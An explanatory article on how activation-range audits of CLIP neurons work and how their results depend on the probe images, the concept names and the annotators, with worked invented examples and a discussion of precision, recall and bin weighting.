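# How images, concept names and annotators limit activation-range audits of CLIP

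## How an activation-range audit of CLIP works

CLIP is an AI model that measures how well a picture and a piece of text match. OpenAI announced it in early 2021, and two months later *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) described what some of the model's individual units, called neurons, respond to. One neuron responds to photographs of spiders, the written word "spider" and the comic-book hero Spider-Man. For three neurons, the team also collected images that excite or inhibit the neuron to different degrees, and one team member sorted these images by hand to estimate which subjects appear at each level. This procedure is an activation-range audit. Its result depends on the neuron, the images the auditor runs through the model, the names the auditor has for sorting them, and who does the sorting.

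### CLIP, its neurons and their activations

CLIP has two parts. An image encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers (a vector), and a text encoder turns a caption into another vector of the same length. Bu and Gandelsman (2025), in *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition*, explain how the two come to fit together: training adjusts both encoders on a huge collection of captioned web images, so that the vectors of a matching picture and caption point in nearly the same direction. The measure of fit is the cosine similarity

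$$\cos\theta=\frac{u\cdot v}{|u|\,|v|}$$

where $u$ is the picture's vector, $v$ the caption's vector, $\theta$ the angle between them, $u\cdot v$ the sum of the products of their matching entries, and $|u|$ and $|v|$ their lengths. The value is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they stand at right angles. To classify a picture, a user writes a caption such as "a photo of a dog" for each candidate class and takes the class whose caption scores highest.

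*Clipstral* (2026) still uses separate image and text encoders, as CLIP does, and *MS-Resampler* (2026) describes CLIP-type encoders as the standard visual component of language models that accept images. What a CLIP encoder has learned to group together can therefore affect systems that few people would think of as CLIP.

Goh and colleagues studied the image encoder in versions of CLIP where it is a ResNet, a network that passes a picture through many layers of small filters. Their plots do not cover the versions that use a vision transformer instead. In their study, a neuron is one channel of the last filter layer, and the mid-sized model they studied most has about 2,560 of them. For each picture, a channel produces a coarse grid of values, one per location in the image. To get a single number per picture, called the neuron's activation, an auditor has to reduce the grid somehow, for instance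 by averaging it.

A ResNet replaces every negative value in a channel with zero before passing the values on. Audits often use the number from just before this step, because afterwards a picture that nearly excited the neuron and one that strongly inhibited it would both have a value of zero.

### Why the auditors looked beyond the strongest activations

The quick way to find out what a neuron responds to is to look at the pictures that activate it most. OpenAI's plain-language summary of the work lists this as one of two basic tools. The other is feature visualization, in which a program generates an image that activates the neuron as strongly as possible. Names like "Spider-Man neuron" come from this kind of evidence.

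But a neuron's top few pictures, out of millions, show little about the rest of its range. Goh and colleagues argued that understanding a neuron requires the full spectrum, including pictures that activate it weakly, almost activate it or strongly inhibit it. Weak activations can reveal associations. For example, a neuron that responds most strongly to Donald Trump also responds, less strongly, to Mike Pence. Nick Cammarata, who made the plots and labelled more than 1,500 images for them, found that negative activations often have a recognisable subject too, and that some neurons respond to different things at medium and at high strength.

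Human studies, however, usually ask people only whether a description fits the most activating inputs, as Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*. This leaves open whether the description also fits inputs with lower activations.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) supports examining the extremes of a neuron's activation range. It found that neurons in a language model have most of their influence on later computation above the 97th percentile of activation and below the 3rd. That model lets negative values through, whereas a ResNet-based CLIP sets them to zero. The negative end of a CLIP audit is therefore evidence about what pushes a neuron down, but the difference between mild and strong inhibition never reaches the later layers.

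### The procedure

Goh and colleagues adapted their method from a 2020 labelling of a curve-detecting neuron in an older vision model. It runs as follows.

1. The auditor runs a large set of images through CLIP and records the neuron's activation for each. These images are the probe set. Goh and colleagues used a validation set, which came from the same distribution as CLIP's training images.
2. The auditor takes the interval between the strongest inhibition and the strongest excitation and cuts it into activation bins of equal width.
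3. From each bin the auditor draws the same number of images. Strong activations are so rare that the team had to check millions of images to fill the outermost bins.
4. An annotator looks through the sample without seeing the activations and picks categories that stand out, guided by whatever hypothesis the team already has about the neuron. The available names make up the concept vocabulary.
5. The annotator assigns the images to these categories, still without seeing the activations.
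6. For each bin, the auditor plots the share of images in each category.

Steps 4 and 5 blind the annotator because someone who knows that a picture excited the "Trump neuron" will look harder for Trump in it. The blinding is only partial, since the annotator still knows the hypothesis.

Drawing equal numbers of images from activation bins of equal width lets the plot cover the whole range. Most activations are near zero, and they become roughly exponentially rarer towards the ends, so a random sample would consist almost entirely of images to which the neuron barely responds.

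The quantity on the vertical axis is an estimate of a conditional probability, the chance that a picture contains concept $c$ given that its activation lies in bin $k$:

$$\hat P(c \mid \text{activation in bin } k)=\frac{h_{c,k}}{n_k}$$

Here $n_k$ is the number of images in bin $k$ that the annotator labelled, and $h_{c,k}$ is the number of those in which the annotator found the concept.

The horizontal axis shows activation in standard deviations from zero. Raw activations have an arbitrary scale, because doubling a neuron's output and halving the weights that the next layer applies to it would leave an ordinary network's results unchanged. Dividing by the neuron's standard deviation over the dataset removes this scale and makes different neurons roughly comparable. Measuring from zero rather than the average keeps the point where a neuron starts to pass on a signal at zero on the axis.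 Goh and colleagues warn that activations have much thicker tails than a bell curve. A value ten standard deviations out would essentially never occur on a bell curve, but some pictures of Trump lie more than 30 out.

### An invented audit

In an example with made-up numbers, an auditor runs a million pictures through CLIP and finds that one neuron's activations range from −4 to 16 standard deviations. The auditor cuts this range into five bins, draws 20 pictures from each, and asks an annotator to sort the 100 pictures into three categories.

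| Bin | Activation (standard deviations) | Pictures in probe set | Lighthouse | Other seaside | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4 to 0 | 600,000 | 0 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| 2 | 0 to 4 | 390,000 | 0 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| 3 | 4 to 8 | 9,500 | 4 of 20 | 10 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| 4 | 8 to 12 | 450 | 12 of 20 | 5 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| 5 | 12 to 16 | 50 | 18 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 1 of 20 |

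The estimated share of lighthouses climbs from 0% in the two lowest bins to 20%, 60% and then 90%. The share of seaside pictures without a lighthouse peaks at 50% in the middle bin. An auditor would probably call this a lighthouse neuron that also responds, less strongly, to the sea. These shares are rough, because finding 12 lighthouses in 20 pictures is compatible with a true share from about 39% to 78%.

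The precision of an activation range is the share of its pictures that contain the concept. For a single bin, this is the height of the bar, so bin 5 has an estimated precision of 90% for lighthouses. For several bins, each bin's precision is weighted by the number of pictures it holds. Bins 4 and 5 together hold 500 pictures, of which an estimated 270 and 45 show lighthouses, so their combined precision is an estimated 63%. Pooling the labels would give 30 out of 40, or 75%, which is too high because half of the labelled pictures come from bin 5, which holds only a tenth of the 500.

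Recall is the share of all pictures containing the concept that fall within the chosen range. Bin 3 holds 1,900 lighthouse pictures (20% of 9,500), six times as many as bins 4 and 5 combined, though 20% looks low on the plot. If bins 1 and 2 contain none, the recall of the top two bins is about 14%. If one picture in 200 in bin 2 shows a lighthouse, recall drops to about 8%. A sample of 20 from bin 2 would miss those lighthouses nine times out of ten, so the same table can fit both cases. Goh and colleagues note that their own plots show a neuron's precision but not its recall.

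Both quantities depend on prevalence, the share of pictures in a given set that contain the concept, which can differ widely between sets. Lighthouses appear in 34% of the 100 labelled pictures but in about 0.2% of the probe set, assuming bins 1 and 2 contain none.

The literature does not use "precision" and "recall" consistently. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) treats a concept as a prediction of when the neuron is active, so its "recall" is precision as defined here, and its "precision" is recall. In its example, a neuron is active for two pictures of dogs and one of a cat, and inactive for a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. All three active pictures show both pets and animals, so "pet" and "animal" each have perfect precision as defined here. Only recall distinguishes them, because the neuron is active for every pet but only half of the animals. An auditor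 therefore can't tell from a tall bar in the top bin whether the chosen concept is too broad.

### What the procedure leaves to the auditor

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng list the probe set and the source of the concept labels as separate components of any such evaluation. For an audit with human labels, it helps to split the label source into the available concept names and the people who apply them. The probe set, the names and the annotators can each change while the invented neuron stays the same.

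The audit's result depends on which images the auditor uses. Suppose the probe set contains no lighthouses. The highest activation is now 7 on the old scale, and the five bins run from −4 to 7. The top bin starts at 4.8 and contains the sort of picture that used to be in the middle of the range. Of its 20 images, 12 show the seaside, so the auditor reports a seaside neuron. The plot gives no sign that lighthouses would have produced activations above 7. Outside researchers have to choose their own probe images because OpenAI trained its best CLIP models on a private set of 400 million samples, according to the datasheet for the open image collection *LAION-5B*.

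The plot also depends on which concept names the annotator is given. If the annotator relabels the original 100 pictures with one more name, "tortoise", 5 of the 6 leftover pictures in bin 3 turn out to show tortoises. The new plot has a tortoise bar of 25% in that bin, taller than the lighthouse bar. The first plot counted those tortoises under "everything else". Names can also be too coarse. If a single category, "coast", replaces the two seaside ones, its shares rise smoothly through 5%, 20%, 70%, 85% and 95%, and the plot no longer shows lighthouses separately. Goh and colleagues wrote their own categories for each neuron, including the one they call the "mental illness" neuron.

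The tortoises make the neuron look polysemantic, meaning it responds to several unrelated concepts. Goh and colleagues checked 50 CLIP neurons and classed 76% as interpretable, 18% as polysemantic with recognisable parts and 6% as neither. They based their preliminary survey of the layer on generated images, top pictures and top words, so it could easily have missed concepts that appear only at middling activations.

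Researchers again disagree about how common such neurons are. In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata now holds that most neurons have one main job, but that the count depends heavily on how weak an activation one includes. Tigges and colleagues add that the answer can also depend on what counts as a single concept. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that neurons in language models contribute two unrelated concepts to the output at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. That finding concerns what a neuron contributes in a single case, whereas an activation-range audit looks only at what excites or inhibits the neuron. A neuron that rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once can still be excited by lighthouses in one case and tortoises in another.

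Finally, the result can change if a second person labels the same images using the three original names. In bin 3, the first annotator had filed 10 pictures under "other seaside", and the second notices tiny lighthouses on the horizon in 5 of them. This raises the lighthouse share in that bin from 20% to 45%. Both people were careful, but they disagree about whether a few pixels of lighthouse make a lighthouse picture. Because bin 3 is so large, the estimated number of lighthouse pictures in it rises from 1,900 to 4,275, and the recall of the top two bins falls from 14% to about 7%. In the published CLIP audits, this judgement rested largely with one person, since the credits name only Cammarata as having labelled images for the plots.

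## Which images reach the bins

An annotator can only label a concept that appears in the images the auditor provides. The probe set must therefore contain images that show the concept, and the auditor must draw at least one of them. A bigger probe set is more likely to contain such images, but in most bins only a bigger labelling sample makes the auditor more likely to draw one.

### The chance of missing a concept

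Suppose that a share $p$ of the images in some source show a concept, and the auditor takes $N$ of its images at random. Each image lacks the concept with probability $1-p$, so the chance that all of them lack it is

$$P(\text{none in the probe set})=(1-p)^N\approx e^{-pN}$$

If a concept appears in 1 of every 100,000 images, a probe set of 50,000 images has about a 61% chance of containing no example of it. For a set of one million, that chance is about 1 in 22,000. An auditor who wants a 95% chance of at least one example needs about $3/p$ images, where $p$ is the fraction of images that contain the concept. Here that is 300,000 images.

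The formula treats every image as an independent draw, but web collections contain many duplicates. *LAION-5B*, an open collection of 5.85 billion captioned web images, includes an estimated 700 million duplicates, according to *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025). Ten copies of one photograph give the auditor only one distinct example of a concept, so the effective size of a scraped probe set is smaller than its file count.

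A count of famous faces gives an idea of real values of $p$. In *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*, Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024) used face recognition to look for ten very popular celebrities in 100,000 random images from the English part of LAION-5B. They matched 52 faces to Abraham Lincoln, 16 to Donald Trump, 2 to Oprah Winfrey and none to Anne Hathaway, Ben Affleck or Stephen King. Some of the matches may be wrong, because the team set its matching threshold on reference photos of celebrities rather than random faces. A celebrity with no matches could also still appear in many images in the full dataset. If 1 image in 100,000 showed Hathaway, a sample of this size would miss her 37% of the time, but the full 2.32 billion English pairs would include about 23,000 pictures of her.

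The second filter is the draw from each bin. In the invented lighthouse audit, the auditor ran a million pictures through CLIP and drew 20 from each of five bins. Suppose that ten of the million show a hermit crab, which again makes 1 in 100,000. The chance that the annotator sees none of them depends on where they fall:

| Bin that holds all ten crab pictures | Pictures in the bin | Chance that none of the 20 drawn shows a crab |
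|---|---|---|
| 2 | 390,000 | 99.95% |
| 3 | 9,500 | 98% |
| 4 | 450 | 63% |
| 5 | 50 | 0.3% |

So the audit would almost certainly find crabs that excite the neuron strongly but miss those that excite it moderately. To have a 95% chance of seeing a crab in bin 3, the auditor would have to label about 2,500 pictures from that bin. Running another million images through the model wouldn't help, because crabs' share of the bin would stay the same. If the concept makes up a share $q$ of a large bin and the auditor draws $n$ pictures, the chance of missing it is about $(1-q)^n$, which doesn't depend on the size of the probe set.

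### The audit of the Trump neuron

Goh and colleagues labelled about 650 images for their Trump neuron. More than 90% of the images with activations above 30 standard deviations had to do with Trump. The neuron responds strongly to photographs, effigies and caricatures of him, and to political symbols such as "Make America Great Again" hats. The images that inhibit it most include musicians such as Eminem, civil rights activists such as Martin Luther King Jr., the video game Fortnite and rainbow flags.

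The team was surprised that all four images in the category for black and gay rights strongly inhibited the neuron. Four images are enough to raise a suspicion, but the audit came close to missing the category. If a sample this size typically yields four images from this category, then a category that typically yields two would be absent from about one audit in seven, and nobody would know to look into it.

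The team searched Google Images for "black rights" and "gay rights" and took the top ten results for each term without checking the activations first. These images reliably produced activations roughly 3 to 6 standard deviations below zero. Broad symbols had a weaker effect, and a picture of several black teenagers raising their fists measured −2.5. Rainbow flags and photos of Martin Luther King Jr. consistently reached −4 or lower.

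The plot estimates how common a category is among images at a given activation, whereas the follow-up search measured which activations the category produces. Every rainbow flag could land at −4 and flags could still be a tiny share of the images there, since many other things might land there too. The follow-up is therefore good evidence that such images inhibit the neuron, but any estimate of how much of its negative range they account for still depends on the original four images.

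In a separate test, the team searched for photos of eleven public figures, among them Trump, Mike Pence, Hillary Clinton, Jeff Bezos and Nelson Mandela, each "giving a speech at a microphone". They threw out photos without a clear view of the face and plotted the median activation for each person. The shared setting matters because if Trump's photos had shown rallies and Bezos's had shown offices, the neuron might have been responding to the rally. The team found that the neuron's response follows an informal sense of how closely people associate each figure with Trump.

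Goh and colleagues warn that images collected in this way may not represent their category. A search engine's first ten results for "gay rights" probably show a lot of flags and marches, and the most recognisable symbols inhibited the neuron most. A sample with fewer such symbols might have shown weaker inhibition. The search terms also came from the audit. The team searched for "gay rights" because a few such images had already passed both filters, so the search could confirm that category but could not find one missing from the 650 images.

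### Where the images come from

The value of $p$ depends on the source. Auditors of vision models have mostly chosen among four kinds, and each leaves out different things.

#### Held-out training data

The team at OpenAI could use images from the same distribution as CLIP's training data. Concepts are about as common in such a probe set as they were in training, so the set has few gaps that the model doesn't share. It contains few images of whatever was rare on the English-language web in 2019, when OpenAI gathered the data. Goh and colleagues suspect that data from 2016 would have produced a Hillary Clinton neuron as well. Few others can use this source, since the training set is private. Hong, Kohno and colleagues note in *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) that a later project reconstructed the 500,000 web queries used to collect the training set and built a similar dataset from them.

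Even held-out data can lack concepts that the model has learned. A concept in one of every million images would have appeared about 400 times among CLIP's 400 million training pairs, yet a probe set of a million images would miss it 37% of the time. Four hundred examples may well be enough to learn from. Verma and colleagues estimated that Stable Diffusion 1.1, an image generator, starts to produce recognisable likenesses of celebrities at about 364 training images and of politicians at about 234. CLIP has a different task and seems to learn more gradually. Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) tested CLIP models on thousands of concepts in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* and found that accuracy rises by a roughly constant amount each time the number of training examples grows tenfold. A rare concept may therefore affect a neuron only weakly, which would put images of that concept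 in the crowded middle bins, where the auditor is least likely to draw them.

The extreme bins are hard to fill because strong activations are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that every six standard deviations cut the number of images tenfold. About 1 image in 100,000 would then reach 30 standard deviations, and finding 20 of them would take about two million images. The millions of images that Goh and colleagues checked helped fill the ends of the range but did not increase the number of labels in the middle.

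#### Web-scraped collections

Most outside researchers who want something close to CLIP's training data use LAION. For example, *LLM-assisted Concept Discovery* (Hoang, Vu and Thai, 2024) probed a CLIP ResNet with one million images from LAION-400M, an earlier and smaller release. By the formula above, a set of that size will almost always contain at least one picture of a concept that occurs once in 100,000 images, but it will contain only about ten on average.

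LAION is an awkward source of images for auditing CLIP because its makers used CLIP to filter it. They scored how well each image matched its caption and discarded about 90% of the candidates as weak matches. If CLIP placed a photo captioned "tortoise" close to lighthouses, the pair would score low and the filter would probably drop it. An auditor checking whether CLIP has a lighthouse neuron that also responds to tortoises would therefore be searching a collection that lacks some of the best evidence.

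Hong and colleagues measured what such a filter removes by applying it to 12.8 million image-text pairs from DataComp, another web-scraped collection, and keeping the best-scoring 30%. The filter removed pairs whose captions contained words such as "gay", "lesbian" or "transgender" at much higher rates than pairs with other identity words. It also removed pairs from non-Western websites at much higher rates. Among images with a single face, those that a face classifier labelled male outnumbered those it labelled female by 42% before filtering and by 64% after. Hong and colleagues think the findings may extend to LAION, whose makers used a similar method. If they do, an outside researcher who repeated the Trump audit with LAION images might well draw fewer than four for the category on black and gay rights.

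The same filter also lets in too many images that contain writing. *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* (2023) found that LAION images with writing in them mostly get higher CLIP scores than images without, and that the scores drop significantly when the writing is erased. Since many CLIP neurons respond to written words as well as to pictures, an audit that uses LAION could make a neuron seem more responsive to text than an audit that uses unfiltered images would.

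Safety filters can remove all the images that would otherwise fill a bin. *LAION-5B* tags about 3% of its images as unsafe for work so that users can exclude them. Goh and colleagues found a CLIP neuron that mainly detects pornography. If an auditor runs that neuron on a filtered set, the top bin will hold whatever images activate it next most strongly, just as removing the lighthouses from the invented audit made its neuron look like a seaside neuron. LAION, the organisation behind the collection, has since replaced it with a version that omits links to suspected child abuse images. No auditor should want those images back, but an audit that uses the new version cannot measure how CLIP responds to such material.

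Switching to another web scrape fills few of these gaps. Udandarao and colleagues searched for 4,029 concepts in several collections of captioned images and found that more than two thirds appeared at almost negligible rates in all of them. Concepts that were scarce in one collection were usually scarce in the others. Concept frequencies correlated at between 0.63 and 0.97 across four collections with very different makers and sizes.

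#### ImageNet

ImageNet's validation set has 50,000 images, 50 for each of 1,000 classes such as "tench" and "goldfish". It suits a network trained to tell those classes apart, and Hoang and colleagues used it with such a network. But in CLIP, Goh and colleagues found neurons for people, emotions, religions, holidays, brands and fictional universes, and they estimated that about 4% of neurons respond to geographic regions. ImageNet has no classes for named people, and its images predate "Make America Great Again" hats by years. For a concept like that hat, $p$ is zero, so increasing $N$ does not help.

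ImageNet also shows a limited range of images for each of its classes. *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION* (2023) matched LAION captions to ImageNet's class names. One version of the resulting dataset has 831,000 images for 938 of the classes, and images of the same class resemble each other less than they do in ImageNet. Classifiers trained on ImageNet lost 10 to 15 percentage points of accuracy on them. An audit with ImageNet might therefore find that a neuron responds to a class without testing it on less typical pictures of that class. However, ImageNet's even class sizes help with rare animals and objects, which a random web sample of the same size would often lack.

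#### Densely labelled scenes

In a collection such as Broden, people have labeled what is in each image, often by outlining each object. An auditor can calculate recall directly, since the labels show which images contain a concept even when the neuron doesn't respond to them. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), which studied three general image networks, took both its images and its list of concept names from Broden. This allows a fair comparison between methods, but it links the limits on images and names, because a concept that the collection's makers didn't label is probably rare in the images and certainly missing from the names. Such a collection may have many images of street lamps and tiled floors but almost none of politicians, comic-book heroes or anxiety, all of which matter in an audit of CLIP.

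### Finding or making the missing images

An auditor who suspects a gap can search for examples or create them. These images should stay out of the audit's percentages, because twenty extra rainbow flags would raise a percentage even though the neuron hadn't changed. Goh and colleagues reported their searched images separately. Used this way, targeted images can show whether a neuron responds to a particular concept, but a person or program must first propose that concept.

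#### Searching

The most direct way to find images of a concept is to search a large collection. *LAION-400M* (2021) came with a search index that compares images by their CLIP vectors. This is a drawback for a CLIP audit, because a search for tortoises returns the pictures that CLIP itself places near the query. The tortoises that CLIP confuses with something else, which are the ones that interest an auditor, would rank low.

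Searching the captions avoids this but misses many relevant images. Of the 120 celebrity faces that Verma and colleagues matched in their random sample, only 6 were in images whose captions named the person. None of the 16 Trump images had his name in the caption. Caption searches also return false matches. On average, only about 60% of the images whose captions mentioned a person or art style showed it. Results also depend on spelling, as the actor Thandiwe Newton appears in 172 images under that name and in 12,177 under "Thandie Newton". Because LAION stores links instead of pictures, Verma and colleagues could download only 74% of the images they wanted.

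Udandarao and colleagues have built a dataset that could supply an audit with images of rare subjects. It contains 130,000 web images, with hand-checked labels, of the 290 concepts that were least frequent across the web collections, including eggnog and the wormsnake. CLIP models scored up to 20 percentage points lower on these images than on ImageNet. An auditor could use the set to test any neuron, but all 290 concepts came from the category names and captions of existing test sets, so it leaves out subjects that no one has thought to test.

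#### Writing and drawing

Since CLIP can read text in images, the easiest test image to make is a picture of a word. Goh and colleagues turned English dictionary words into images and recorded which ones activated each neuron most. They found region neurons this way. For 64 of the roughly 2,560 neurons in their main model, the top five words were all geographic. A dictionary covers far more concepts than two search terms, but only those with a short English name. The team found no case of CLIP responding to the meaning of a word in a non-Latin script, so a word list in Arabic or Chinese would be little use. CLIP can also respond to spelling instead of meaning. One neuron responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip, so an auditor who tried only "Philip" might easily take it for a neuron about a person.

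Drawn images give researchers complete control over what each image contains. *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?* (2025) probed neurons in a transformer version of CLIP with 500 artificial pictures, each containing one to five objects with a choice of five shapes and six colours. Because a program drew the pictures, their exact contents were known, and the experiment didn't need annotators to check for a red triangle. It could find neurons that prefer triangles or the colour pink, but it couldn't show whether one of those neurons responded far more strongly to something the pictures didn't include, such as Spider-Man.

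#### Generating

Image generators can produce realistic pictures of almost anything the auditor can describe, and some methods use them to check a proposed explanation of a neuron. After proposing a concept for a neuron, Hoang and colleagues had a language model list closely related concepts and an image generator draw both the concept and its relatives. For a CLIP neuron with the proposed concept "nfl team merchandise", the counterexamples included merchandise for tennis teams. The score is the chance that a picture of the concept activates the neuron more than a counterexample does, and for this neuron it was 0.984. This is a demanding test of whether the description is too broad, because the counterexamples are so similar to the concept. It doesn't test whether the neuron also responds to something unrelated, such as tortoises, because the generator draws only the concept and its close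 relatives.

*LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) revises its guess at a neuron's concept over ten rounds. It starts with ten ImageNet class names, the five that excite the neuron most and five chosen at random. In each round, a language model uses the scores so far to suggest a new concept, a generator draws five pictures of it, and the neuron's average activation on them becomes the concept's score. After the last round, the method picks the highest-scoring concept. In the networks they tested, which did not include CLIP, the language model's suggestions beat the starting list for about a quarter of neurons. One neuron's label changed from "pool table" to "weightlifting". But the starting names still mattered. The method did poorly on a neuron for graduation attire, and Zaigrajew and colleagues attribute this partly to the ImageNet names, which were unrelated to the feature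 and gave the language model nothing to build on. They add that with a polysemantic neuron the search may pursue one concept and never try the others.

Image generators can also fail on rare concepts. Udandarao and colleagues prompted three generators with their list of such concepts, and many of the pictures were wrong, including the wrong bird for "chuck-will's-widow" and no recognisable ocarina. Stable Diffusion was trained on LAION images, so it is weakest on much the same subjects that a LAION probe set lacks. A low activation for a generated ocarina may only mean that the picture doesn't show an ocarina, so the auditor has to check the picture.

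*DEXTER* (2025) relies least on the auditor's guesses. It adjusts a prompt step by step so that the generated image activates a chosen neuron of an image classifier as strongly as possible, rather than proposing concepts in words. The auditor therefore doesn't have to suspect graduation gowns in advance. However, the method is limited to images the generator can produce, and it rewards only the highest activation. It can suggest what belongs in the top bin of an activation-range audit, but it supplies no examples for the rest of the range, including the middle, where a random draw is likely to miss a rare concept.

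## What bins across the activation range show and hide

Labelling the same number of images from every bin lets a plot cover a neuron's whole activation range, but the plot then doesn't show how many images each bin contains.

### Precision without recall

If the number of images fell tenfold with every six standard deviations, the bin from 24 to 30 would hold one image for every 10,000 in the bin from 0 to 6. Both bins would still have the same width on the plot and get 20 labels each.

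Suppose an auditor runs two million images through CLIP and looks at two activation bins. The bin of strong activations holds 1 in every 100,000 images, and 90% of those show the concept. The bin around zero holds 90% of all images, and only 0.1% of those show it.

| Bin | Images in the bin | Images with the concept | Chance that 20 labels include no example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 20 | 18 | 0% |
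| Near zero | 1,800,000 | 1,800 | 98% |

Only about 1% of the concept's images, 18 of at least 1,818, are in the strong bin. But an annotator who labels 20 images from the near-zero bin will usually find no images of the concept. The plot would then show a bar of 90% in the strong bin and nothing around zero, and a reader could easily but wrongly conclude that nearly every image of the concept excites the neuron strongly.

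The plot still correctly shows the neuron's precision at very strong activations, where the concept is almost always present. Goh and colleagues explain that it can't also show recall, because images of a rare category that fail to activate the neuron fall near zero, where images of other things far outnumber them.

Labeling more images narrows the recall estimate only slowly. If an auditor finds no examples among 20 images from the near-zero bin, the true share there could still be as high as about 14%, so based on those labels alone, the strong bin's recall could be anywhere from less than 0.01% to 100%. With 3,000 labels, the auditor would expect to find three examples, and the recall estimate would still range from about 0.3% to 5%.

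Labelling mistakes greatly distort the count of a rare concept among images with near-zero activation. If the concept is present in 1 of every 1,000 of these images, an annotator who wrongly sees it in another 1 of every 1,000 would double its apparent count. The 2020 study of a curve-detecting neuron left out a plot of precision against recall because such mistakes could have dominated the recall figures.

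Low recall can also have more than one cause. The 1,800 images near zero may show the concept in a corner, or the neuron may respond to something narrower than the auditor's name for it. Looking at the missed images would help auditors tell which, but an audit with 20 labels per bin seldom includes any.

### Weighting the bins

An auditor can partly correct the picture by weighting every bin by the images it holds, as in the lighthouse example. Let $w_k$ be the share of all probe images that fall in bin $k$, and $\hat p_k$ the concept's estimated precision there. The estimated prevalence in the whole probe set, and the estimated recall of a range $R$ made up of several bins, are then

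$$\hat P(c)=\sum_k w_k\,\hat p_k \qquad\text{and}\qquad \widehat{\text{recall}}(R)=\frac{\sum_{k\in R} w_k\,\hat p_k}{\sum_k w_k\,\hat p_k}$$

The auditor can compute the weights $w_k$ without an annotator by counting the activations in each bin. But in the big bins, a small change in $\hat p_k$ has a large effect on the estimated number of images with the concept. In the example above, changing one of the 20 labels in the near-zero bin moves that estimate by 90,000, while changing one in the strong bin moves it by one. An auditor who wants to estimate recall should therefore use nearly all the labels near zero, which would leave few for the ends of the range.

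Counting every image equally also has a drawback. The curve-detecting neuron in InceptionV1, an older image classifier, activates positively in only 11% of cases. When the team redrew its plot with the bins in their true proportions, the strong activations were too rare to see. Most of the images classed as curves fell where the neuron fired weakly or not at all, because so many images fall there. The team doubted that this was a sensible way to judge a neuron, since a neuron that outputs zero passes nothing on.

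Its alternative was to weight each part of the range by how much it contributes to the neuron's average output. If $\bar a_k$ is the mean activation in bin $k$ after negative values become zero, the concept's share of the expected activation is

$$\frac{\sum_k w_k\,\bar a_k\,\hat p_k}{\sum_k w_k\,\bar a_k}$$

By this measure, curves and imperfect curves made up 55% for the neuron, for which Nick Cammarata had sorted more than 800 images by hand. The team took this as support for calling the neuron a curve detector and attributed the rest to labelling errors and misfires.

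The choice of weights can change an audit's apparent result completely. Applied to the invented lighthouse audit, with the midpoint of each bin as its mean activation and zero for the negative bin, the three methods give:

| What counts equally | Lighthouse | Other seaside | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each bin | 34% | 21% | 45% |
| Each image in the probe set | 0.2% | 11% | 89% |
| Each unit of activation | 1.7% | 22% | 76% |

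Going by the last row, few people would call this a lighthouse neuron, although 90% of the pictures in its top bin show lighthouses. The 55% for curves is impressive by comparison. But the last row is sensitive to the crowded bin from 0 to 4. If that bin's mean activation were 0.5 instead of 2, the lighthouse share would rise to almost 6%. The method also assumes that a neuron's influence is proportional to its activation. The curve team pointed out that strong activations matter more than that where a network passes on only the highest value in a neighbourhood.

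### A neuron with one subject at the top and another in the middle

One of the three CLIP neurons that Goh and colleagues audited responds more strongly to the word "Ghana" than to any other word. The team labelled over 400 images for it. At strong activations, the images mostly show flags, country names and other national associations, including maps, television networks, mobile phone companies and the endings of web addresses. At medium activations, the neuron responds to people of African descent, and the pattern seems to be mostly about ethnicity. The team had not seen such a distinct change of subject between medium and strong activations in the neurons it had previously studied closely.

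Goh and colleagues suggest this is because any picture of a person carries some information about ethnicity, which is weak evidence for a region of the world, while flags are much less common in pictures but are strong evidence when they appear. If that is right, people and flags are both clues to the same place, and the neuron adds them up with different weights.

Equal-width bins work well for this neuron. The most activating images alone would have suggested that it responds to African flags and place names, while a random sample would have contained hardly any flags. But the plot understates how often ethnicity is involved, because medium activations are much more common than strong ones. To judge what usually activates this neuron, a reader would need to give the middle bins more weight than their width in the plot suggests.

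The audit of the "mental illness" neuron found a more gradual change. The neuron's strongest activations come from words such as "depression", "anxiety" and "therapy", and its low to medium activations come from common negative emotions such as sadness. A single broad description could cover both.

### How much of a neuron's effect comes from its strongest activations

Labels can show that images in the middle of the activation range share a subject of their own, but finding out whether the model uses that subject requires an experiment on the model. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2024) reports such an experiment on ResNet-50. ResNet-50 has the same general design as the CLIP models in the audits, but it was trained to sort images into the ImageNet classes, without captions.

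They switched off each neuron in turn by replacing its activation with zero, and measured what changed for each of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. An image's impact $I$ is the average of two changes, one in whether the network classifies it correctly and one in the network's loss, a measure of how far its predictions are from the right answer. Each change counts as a fraction of the network's total over all images. They then sorted the images by the neuron's activation and computed how much of the total impact came from the top fraction $\beta$:

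$$TI(\beta)=\frac{\sum_{\text{top }\beta}|I|}{\sum_{\text{all}}|I|}$$

If every image mattered equally, the top 10% would account for 10% of the effect. The averages were:

| Images with the highest activations | Number of images | Share of effect, all layers | First layer | Last block of layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.03% | 15 | 0.26% | 0.05% | 0.32% |
| Top 0.2% | 100 | 1.5% | 0.3% | 2.0% |
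| Top 2% | 1,000 | 10% | 2.7% | 14% |
| Top 10% | 5,000 | 31% | 12% | 39% |
| Top 50% | 25,000 | 77% | 55% | 85% |

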